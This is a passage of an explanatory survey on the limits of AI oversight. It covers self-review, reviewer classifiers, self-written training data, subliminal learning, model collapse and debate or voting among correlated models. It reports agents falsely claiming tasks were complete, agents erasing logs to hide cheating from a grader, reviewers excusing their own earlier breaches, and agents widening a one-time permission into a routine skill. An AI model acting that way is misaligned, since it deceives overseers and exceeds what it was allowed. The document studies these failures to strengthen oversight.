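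The effect on safety judgements could be larger. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when they reviewed it in the conversation where they had written it. They had written the code after a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that the agent reads. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor giving it more time to reason made much difference.

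Khullar and colleagues note that moving the action into a new context easily avoids this failure, which is a reason to use a fresh instance as the reviewer. Their tests were short and simple, though, and a reviewer with a fresh context can still miss most errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. A fresh session found 27% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28%. Fresh review was clearly better only than a second review in the original session, which found 23%. This is a small study by one author, and the model had not made the errors itself, so the results are better evidence of how much any reviewer misses than of a model's leniency towards its own work.

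### Does it report the breach?

An agent can also give a false account of what it did. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks working with agents that had email, chat and control of a computer. In several cases the agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it was not. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents tried to erase or alter their logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader.

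Both companies therefore give the decision to a reviewer separate from the agent proposing the action. Trębacz and colleagues argue that training the main agent to complete the user's task gives it a reason to treat an approval step as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only job is to decide on the action. Anthropic also removes the agent's prose before the classifier reads the record, leaving the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent cannot persuade the reviewer that "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". When Anthropic put the agent's messages and the results of its commands back in, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. However, without them the classifier sometimes cannot tell where a detail came from, such as the name of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

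### The conditional miss rate

A fresh instance that reads only the commands can still share the author's blind spots, because it has the same parameters. Suppose an author errs in 10% of cases, and tests show that a reviewer misses 10% of errors in general. Out of 1,000 cases, the author gets 100 wrong and the reviewer seems likely to miss ten of them, so 1% of all cases would get through. But the 10% miss rate came from errors of all kinds by all kinds of authors. The correct calculation is

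P(error gets through) = P(author errs) × P(reviewer misses it, given that this author made it)

The last term is the conditional miss rate. If the reviewer misses 60% of this author's errors, 60 of the 100 get through, or 6% of all cases. The reviewer's score on the general test is unchanged, but the system lets through six times as many errors as the developer expected.

A model reviewing its own output might miss errors because it favours text like its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a simple comparison of scores cannot prove this bias, since a model may rate its own answers higher because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids the problem by holding the answer fixed and comparing how different judges rank it. Every model it tested on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names did not help.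 The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about as much as their own, so a reviewer from the same family may be a poor substitute for an outside one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a less suspicious explanation, which is that judges are uncertain on hard questions. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than another model's and measured how often the judge still preferred its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a third model, and the judges often preferred that one too. On average, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

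That finding is reassuring for a contest between models, because the judge's errors come mostly from confusion and only slightly from bias. It is bad news for a safety check, because the judge errs on questions it cannot answer well itself, and an author with the same parameters will make its mistakes on the same questions. Removing the bias entirely would not change this part of the conditional miss rate.

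Few studies have measured self-review directly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, studied a code reviewer at OpenAI that uses the same underlying model as Codex, the system that writes the code. The reviewer found known bugs more often in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and the difference grew when it had less time to think. The gap looked smaller in everyday use, where programmers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's work and 53% of its comments on human work. OpenAI judged the reviewer similarly effective on both. However, these percentages measure how useful the comments were and don't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

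Even a human and a model can miss the same things. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, each tester met one dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. The classifier let 116 of the commands through. At their overall rate, the testers would have blocked about 16 of those, but they blocked only six. Adding a human to the classifier therefore helped less than one would expect from their separate miss rates.

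To estimate the conditional miss rate, a developer has to test the reviewer on breaches by the author it will actually review, because stored examples from elsewhere can mislead. When Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate another model's code presented as its own earlier work, the score stayed at 0.99, and the leniency appeared only with code the reviewer had really written. But a developer can only test on breaches that somebody has found. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, and OpenAI's known bugs were bugs people had already identified. Both sets omit breaches that nobody noticed, so the true miss rates are probably higher.

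## Self-instruction: models that write their own tasks, notes and training data

If a reviewer wrongly approves the login to the live customer database, it lets one action through. But the agent may then write in its notes that the way to reproduce a double charge is to log in with the administrator's password. The next instance to work on the billing program reads the note and may log in again, even if nobody meant the permission to last.

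In self-instruction, a model writes instructions that it, a copy or a successor will follow. An agent may write plans, notes or procedures while it works, and the scaffold adds them to the context of later calls. The model's parameters stay the same, so a person can delete a bad line from the saved text. A model may also write training data. Training the same model or a successor on this data changes its parameters, and deleting a bad example after training doesn't undo its effect.

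### Notes and skills that outlast a task

The task-list agents of 2023 kept little more than a list of tasks. BabyAGI ran three prompts in a loop. The first carried out the task at the top of the list, the second wrote new tasks based on the result, and the third reordered the list. At every step, AutoGPT had GPT-4 write its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and the next command. Both quickly became famous, but the models of the time were bad at noticing that a plan had failed, and many runs repeated the same steps without making progress.

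Current agents carry much more from one task to the next. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of several hundred papers, lists memories, tools and skills, workflow rules and, in some systems, the model's parameters. A memory might be a user's preference or a fact about the code. A skill is a procedure, often drawn from the record of a successful task, that the agent loads for similar tasks.

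Agents tend to save procedures that worked. As Chen and colleagues point out, a procedure's success is evidence that it is useful, but doesn't authorise the agent to use it elsewhere. For example, a programmer may have allowed an agent to log in once to investigate one complaint. Once the agent saves this as a skill, logging in looks like standard procedure for every complaint. The agent has then broadened a narrow permission, even though nothing harmful entered its memory. The survey cites experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe.

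Mistakes can enter memory in the same way. The Reflexion agent's lesson about the mug and the lamp was partly wrong, but the scaffold soon dropped old lessons. A permanent note that wrongly traces the double charge to the time-zone code could send every later instance to the wrong file, and some would add their own notes based on the first one. Deleting the first note would then leave the others in place. Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on keeping bad material out of memory, but little on repairing what agents had already derived from it.

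Rules can also disappear when a long-running agent repeatedly condenses its notes to fit its context. Suppose each rewrite keeps the rule "never change live customer data" with probability 0.97, and the rule never returns once it is gone. The probability that it survives n rewrites is 0.97ⁿ, which is 0.40 for 30 rewrites. Each rewrite would have to keep the rule with probability of about 0.998 to give it a 95% chance of surviving all 30.

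The 0.97 is illustrative, not measured. A short rule at the top of the file may survive every time, while a qualification in the middle of a paragraph may disappear at once. Prohibitions seem especially vulnerable, because a summary of what helped with the job tends to omit rules that never came up. The obvious protection is to keep the rules in a file the agent cannot edit and have the scaffold copy them into every context, but this doesn't help with a restriction that the programmer mentions once in conversation on the first day.

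### How GPT-3 wrote its own lessons

The best-known method for writing training data dates from 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 could continue a text but was bad at following instructions, and examples written by people were expensive. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write nearly all of the examples itself:

1. The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. These formed the starting pool.
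2. A program repeatedly drew eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 used them as a pattern for new ones.
3. GPT-3 wrote examples for each new instruction, usually the input first and then the answer. For tasks that involve choosing a category, it wrote the answer first. Otherwise its examples were lopsided: when the task was to spot grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
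4. A program discarded any new instruction that was too similar to one already in the pool (0.7 or more on a scale of overlapping words from 0 to 1). It also removed tasks about images and examples that gave different answers to the same input. The rest joined the pool.
5. After many rounds the pool held 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means that they continued its training on this smaller, specialised set.

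One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples. The instruction made sense in 92%, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%, and every part was right in 54%. Even so, the fine-tuned model scored 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar tasks, compared with 6.8 for the original GPT-3. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human examples and private user data, scored 40.8.

The data helped a lot despite its many errors because even a wrong answer in the right form showed GPT-3 how to respond to an instruction. Before this training, it mostly answered with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. The training probably brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had, and the result is not evidence that a model can learn new facts from data it writes itself.

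Two later methods took the answers from a better source. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes Alpaca, an early and widely copied example that used Self-Instruct to write the questions but had a stronger OpenAI model answer them. Training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, is known as distillation. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) started from web pages written by people. Its model wrote an instruction that each page could answer, then selected the best pairs for its own training.

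### Models that grade themselves and set their own problems

That selection step can be the basis of a full training method. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and is trained to write answers more like those that scored highest. The new model then repeats the process. Constitutional AI also had models judge answers, but against principles that people had written. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that the judge's competence limits the quality of its scores. If a model confidently believes a falsehood, it will give the falsehood a high score, and training will reinforce it.

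Self-play avoids part of this problem by using tasks that a program can check. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes a short program and an input for it. The scaffold runs the program to check that it works, is safe and gives the same output every time. The model must then predict the output without running the program. Other tasks ask it to find an input for a given output, or to work out the program from examples. People write none of the tasks, but running the programs still supplies information from outside the model.

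Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much depends on that. One model played two roles, a proposer that wrote tasks and a solver that answered them. The proposer's reward was the share of attempts the solver got wrong, so harder tasks brought a higher reward. The researchers varied whether a program had to pass the check before it entered the training set. They also varied whether the solver was rewarded for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. Under the second rule, an answer given in 12 of 16 attempts received a reward of 12/16. They ran the experiments in Python and in a tiny artificial language whose programs always have one definite answer.

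| Check on new tasks | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Matching the real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreeing with itself | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Matching the real output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreeing with itself | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

With the check on, the solver improved even when it was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. The Python runs without the check failed under every reward. When the reward was for agreement, the solver learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward. When the reward was for matching the real output, the proposer drifted towards programs whose output changes between runs, for example because Python prints a set of words in no fixed order, so the solver had no right answer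 to learn. The artificial language doesn't allow such programs, so accuracy there stayed near its starting level.

A developer who watches only test scores can miss the early signs of the problem. When the check let through 5% of the faulty tasks, the gap between the solver's reward for agreement and its real accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test questions did not collapse until the check let through 40%.

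Where a program can check the work, self-written tasks are now nearly as good for training as human-written ones. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), an agent explores a set of simulated apps, invents long tasks and records the states a successful attempt should pass through, so that the solver earns partial credit. On AppWorld, a test that uses such apps, the agent completed 59.67% of tasks after this training and 62.65% after training on tasks prepared by people. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer, and warns that strong filtering remains essential.

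But a filter can only remove faults that it detects. Running a program, for example, shows what it prints but nothing about the other habits of the model that wrote it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 researchers discovered that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model receives a prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers. A student model, which never sees the prompt about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before training.

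The original explanation depends on the two models having the same starting parameters. Whatever makes the teacher favour cats also slightly shifts which numbers it generates. Training the student on those numbers moves its parameters in a similar direction, so the student also acquires the preference. In the first experiments, the effect disappeared when the student came from a different base model.

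In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more consequential behaviour than a love of cats. They modified a teacher so that it always tried to cheat in a chess environment that could only be won by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the board. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating habit. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with a man's name.

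In both cases the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain far more information than the text alone. Some traits transfer only with this extra information. When one teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network, its student picked up part of the skill from the probabilities but none of it from the text. Ordinary text was enough for a simpler skill, counting letters, where a student trained on the text of its teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised its score from 27.3% to 59.8%.

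Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to be a dependable channel. They found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. A student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standard opening prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no such prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

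Part of this objection has not held up. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model while training all its parameters. They also found a much weaker effect between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's favourite animal more than any comparison student did, typically by about 35 percentage points. When teacher and student came from two different model families, 14% of students did, typically by 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models from different families.

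So the risk is greatest when a model trains a copy of itself or a successor built on the same base, which is the usual case in self-instruction. Filtering is a weak defence. In one experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote the training text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each word, but the teacher's preference still passed to the student. Using a teacher from another model family should help more. No one has yet shown that a complex hidden goal can spread this way. Because such goals are hard to produce and measure, Dubiński and colleagues used hacking and the French trigger as stand-ins. Researchers have also looked for similar effects between running agents, without any training.

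### Model collapse

Besides passing on unwanted traits through subliminal learning, training on generated text makes models lose information when it is repeated over generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this loss "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare information disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this exact frequency writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor cannot learn about the disease from this data, and neither can any later generation. Limits of the models and of the training method add further errors. Over many generations, the output becomes more and more uniform.

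To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

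The main reply is that nobody throws the old data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. If each generation's output replaced the earlier data, errors grew. If the output was added to a growing pool that still contained the original stories, errors stayed level or fell. A simple linear model shows why. Let E be the error of the first generation. With replacement, every generation adds another E, so the total after n generations is nE. With accumulation, the newest data make up only 1/i of the pool at generation i and add about E/i². The total is

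E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.65E. The reply was less complete for images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated pictures.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), however, warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse persists when real and generated data are mixed. Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided if a model's error stays below a fixed limit, while Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, require the error to shrink towards zero.

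Turgeman and Tirer study a model that estimates the average and spread of bell-curve data. In every round a new batch arrives, part real and part generated, and the model cannot tell which is which. If α is the generated share of the batch, n the size of the batch and N the size of the whole pool after adding it, then the error goes to zero exactly when the sum over all rounds of

(1 − α) · n/N

grows without limit. Each term is the share of the pool that consists of new real data. Any fixed real share is enough, even 1%, and the share may even fall towards zero if it does so slowly. With no new real data at all, the average squared error of the estimated mean stays within twice its starting value but never disappears. One side would call this collapse and the other would not. Recovery also slows down once more than half of each batch is generated, so sorting real data from generated data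 is still worth the effort.

### Must closed groups of agents become unsafe?

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to safety. They claim in the abstract that it is "impossible" for a group of agents to keep improving itself, stay completely isolated and remain safe at the same time.

The argument starts from an ideal distribution π*, which describes how often each possible output should occur by human standards of safety. The agents' parameters in round t are Θₜ. In an isolated group, the next parameters depend only on the present ones and on chance, and a standard theorem of information theory then gives

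I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I measures how much the parameters reveal about π*. The group can lose information about human standards but never gain any. The second half of the argument is about sampling. Suppose the agents talk only about programming for a whole round. No one asks for help with making a poison, so no refusal appears in the data for the next round, and nothing in the training maintains the habit of refusing.

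The inequality is sound, but it allows the two sides to be equal, so it does not prove that anything must be lost. The decline comes from a separate assumption that a behaviour's probability shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term, if nothing similar appears in the data. This is a claim about how models learn, and it may often be true, but training on programming could also leave refusals unchanged. The argument also assumes that every agent learns only from the latest round of data, the condition under which model collapse is worst. If an equally isolated group kept its original safety examples in the training pool, refusals would keep appearing in its data. The formal conclusion is therefore milder than the abstract and says that isolated groups "typically" become less safe.

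Wang and colleagues also ran two small systems built on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, the agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. Both systems became easier to trick into answering harmful requests and less accurate on a test of common misconceptions. In the first system, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The second system's resistance to tricks declined more slowly, but its accuracy fell faster, perhaps because the summaries repeated errors.

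These results show that safety can decline in such systems, but not that isolation caused the decline. No comparison group received outside data or human checks for the same 20 rounds, and further training can weaken a model's safety even when people supply the data. The attacks were also already working well at the start, when the score was 3.6. The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents founded a mock religion about lobsters and cheered on a call to "break the shackles". Moltbook was not isolated, since people set up the agents and could tell them what to post. The agents also did not train on each other's posts, so these episodes are weak evidence about self-improvement.

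Wang and colleagues propose several remedies but don't test them. A program or a person could screen the data before each round of training. Developers could compare the group with its original version every few rounds and restore that version if the group has drifted too far. They could also mix in some outside data. Each remedy would break the isolation that the argument depends on.

The experiments on self-play and model collapse give some reason to expect that this would work, provided the outside information concerns whatever is at risk. Running a program kept the self-play models accurate, but it can't show whether to refuse a dangerous request. Fresh web pages would help a group of models keep its knowledge of rare diseases, but they might contain no refusals. To preserve safe behaviour, the data or the checks have to include cases where safety is at stake, especially rare ones.

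They also have to be repeated. In the example of the agent's notes, the rule about live customer data had a 40% chance of surviving 30 rewrites. If a person compares the notes with the original instructions after every fifth rewrite and restores whatever is missing, the chance that the rule is present never falls below 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

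## Debate and voting among copies, and the errors they share

Comparing an agent's notes with the original instructions takes a person time, so developers often ask more copies of the model for a second opinion. The simplest way to combine the opinions is a vote. In the billing example, five instances separately name the function that causes the double charge, and developers take the most common answer.

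In debate, each instance also reads the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise its own. Most systems vote after a fixed number of rounds. Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) also describes systems that continue until all instances agree or that let a judge decide. The debaters in these systems cooperate to find one answer. In adversarial debate, which is intended for oversight, models argue for competing answers before a judge who may be unable to find or check the answer alone.

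### What a vote is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each of five instances is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote among enough of them is almost certain to be right, as Condorcet showed for juries in 1785. But if each instance is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

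Copies of a model seldom err independently, though. Let c be the correlation between two instances' results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If each instance is right with probability p, the share of right answers among n instances has variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)c)/n

For independent votes the variance is p(1 − p)/n. It follows, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, that n correlated votes carry as much information as

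n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. Fifty votes with c = 0.5 are worth 50/25.5, or about two. However many instances vote, the total never exceeds 1/c.

Copies of a model have correlated errors even though each picks its words partly at random without seeing the others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied this using rough numerical estimates by 15 models. On any given question, two copies of a model scattered almost independently around that model's average answer (the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.03), but the average answer itself had an error, which every copy shared. Averaging more copies removes the scatter but leaves the shared error. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Their average errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values.

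Shared errors can make voting less accurate than a single answer. Suppose every copy is always right on the easy half of a test and right 40% of the time on the hard half. A single copy scores 70%. A majority vote of five scores 100% on the easy half and 32% on the hard half, or 66% overall, and a thousand votes would bring the score down to 50%. Here c is 0.43, so the five votes count as 1.8 independent ones. The formula measures how much random variation voting removes, so a result above 1 doesn't guarantee that the vote is more accurate than a single answer.

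### Does debate add anything to a vote?

Debate became popular because groups of debating models outscored single models. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) examines how much of that gain came from the discussion and how much from having several answers to count.

In one mathematical model of debate, each agent has a weight for every possible answer. The probability that an agent gives a particular answer is, on average, that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent reads the answers and adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it.

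Suppose five agents all start with a weight of 7 on the right function and 3 on the wrong one, so each gives the right function a probability of 0.7. Each agent then reads all five answers, including its own. On average 3.5 of them are right, so the expected new belief is (7 + 3.5)/(10 + 5), which is 0.7 again. The belief rises to 0.8 if all five answers are right and falls to 0.6 if only two are. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale. So in this model, debate changes what agents believe but doesn't bring them closer to the truth on average.

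The result requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true of identical copies that all read one another. The model also counts every answer equally, so it leaves out what debate is supposed to contribute, which is giving a careful argument more weight than a lucky guess. Whether this omission matters depends on how real language models behave.

Choi and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks, with five agents and two, three or five rounds of debate. Averaged over the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% alone, 74% with the best form of debate and 77% with a vote without debate. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62%, 70% and 72% in the same three conditions. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round, as the theory predicts.

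These averages make debate look somewhat worse than it was. Much of voting's lead with Qwen came from an arithmetic task, on which the vote scored 99% and the best overall form of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, that form of debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. After five rounds of debate on the arithmetic task, the group scored 67%, well below the 81% of a single agent. A martingale does not explain this result, because expected accuracy would stay the same from round to round. On most tasks, debate was about as accurate as a vote but needed ten extra calls for two rounds.

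Debate works much better if agents never abandon a right answer. When the researchers fixed each right answer as soon as it appeared, the score on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This requires an answer key, as the early self-correction experiments did. As a realistic substitute, they had agents keep any answer that matched the majority, or switch to the majority's answer 30% of the time. Debate then averaged about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

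### The replies

The main replies accept the proof but drop one of its assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the first proof with a second, by Hu and others, that debate can beat voting. The second assumes that at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative, and that agents who read this answer give it more weight because it fits better. One right agent can then prevail over four wrong ones, which is impossible under majority voting.

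The two proofs are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about whether an agent can recognise a right answer that it failed to find. Self-reflection depends on the same ability. Debate should therefore help most on problems where checking an answer is easier than finding one, and it should help models that are better at checking. *When Debate Helps* (2026) gives some support for the second prediction. With the same debate procedure, Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over a vote, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained consistently.

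Yoa and colleagues use debate only when it seems likely to help. One agent, the leader, first answers alone, and the scaffold brings in other agents only if the probabilities the leader assigned to its words show that it was unsure. In their tests, this matched the accuracy of multi-agent methods while using little more computation than one agent.

Another reply draws on research showing that human groups do better when members start with different views and say how sure they are. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, applied both ideas to models. They sampled more answers than they needed and started the debate with the most varied set. They also trained agents to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to take the others' scores into account. If confident answers are more often right, giving them more weight moves the group towards the right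 answer, and the martingale property no longer holds. Debate with these two changes beat ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks.

Each change has a weakness. If eight of ten samples agree, that agreement is the best evidence about which answer is right, and picking the most varied answers discards it. The proof that variety helps assumes that more distinct starting answers never lower the chance of success. The confidence scores depend on training that also rewarded right answers. That training can improve the agents individually, so a fair comparison must also have the trained agents vote. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) similarly trains agents to be more accurate when they criticise what they read.

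The martingale result also has little bearing on open-ended work. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the proof requires a fixed list of possible answers, which a story or a design does not have.

### What agents take from each other

Even when debate raises accuracy, the other agents' arguments may not be the cause. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this with a placebo in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Before revising, some agents read other agents' answers, some only their own earlier answer, and some answers to unrelated questions. On difficult word problems with numerical answers, reading the unrelated text helped about as much as rereading their own answer. Revising without seeing other agents' answers raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy after real debate was within three points of that result. In groups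 of identical models, most of the benefit therefore came from answering again.

Debate made the agents more alike. On the same word problems, 30 debating agents gave answers about as varied as 1.8 independent ones, compared with about six for agents that read only their own answer or the placebo. On multiple-choice questions, the group provided little more variety than a single answer, but the agents had agreed almost completely before debating. Mixing models from different families raised the limit on this variety, but changing how the agents communicated did not. Most of the models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

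Newer models may influence each other less. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three models discuss opinion questions, using versions of GPT-5.6 and two open models. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet in every set-up, their final choice matched their initial one in more than 92% of comparisons. The questions had no right answers, so the study did not test accuracy, but it does mean that a transcript full of disagreement is poor evidence that any of the models reconsidered.

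### How often different models make the same mistake

Different language models often make the same mistakes, which may limit how much using models from different companies can reduce the blind spots that copies share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, they matched 60% of the time, against a third by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

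Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Agreement above chance is a low standard, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some questions are hard for everybody. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards and adjusted for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

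However, the only evidence of a question's difficulty was how the models had done on it. If every model has the same blind spot, the question appears hard and their shared errors appear normal. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenAI's models, which looked unrelated when analysed alone and similar once the analysis included other companies' models. They conclude that the data cannot settle which explanation is right.

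Shared errors can limit the benefit of a vote, whatever their cause. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

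Two other studies found higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared three models' calls on shares. The formula for effective votes gives:

| Task | Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging pairs of sentences | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
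| Forecasting | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Calls on shares | Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek | 0.96 | 1.03 |

Part of this correlation comes from surprising events, which can make every forecaster wrong at once. But human forecasters face surprises too, and their errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3. In Kohli's study, human annotators had 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 for the models.

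Correlations between pairs of models can still fail to show whether all the models fail on the same question. Suppose three models each fail two of four questions, and every pair has one failure in common. That shared failure could be the same question for every pair, so that all three models fail it, or a different question for each pair, so that no question is failed by all three. The pairwise correlations are identical in both cases.

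Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model gets wrong, since no method that picks one of the models' answers can get these right. Among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. The count is small, and an error in the answer key would also look like a universal failure. When the models disagreed, it was hard to tell which answer was right. In a group of 15 models, always picking a right answer where one existed would have raised accuracy from 92.3%, the best single model's score, to 96.7%. When Chen had GPT-5-mini choose a model for each question, it chose the same one every time, and accuracy did not improve.

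### Does mixing models help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing model families often helps less than one would hope. If two models accept false claims at rates q₁ and q₂, and their errors have correlation c, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

q₁q₂ + c√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (c) is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering c to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 10% and leaving c at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. Making models more accurate can therefore reduce shared errors more than making them more varied.

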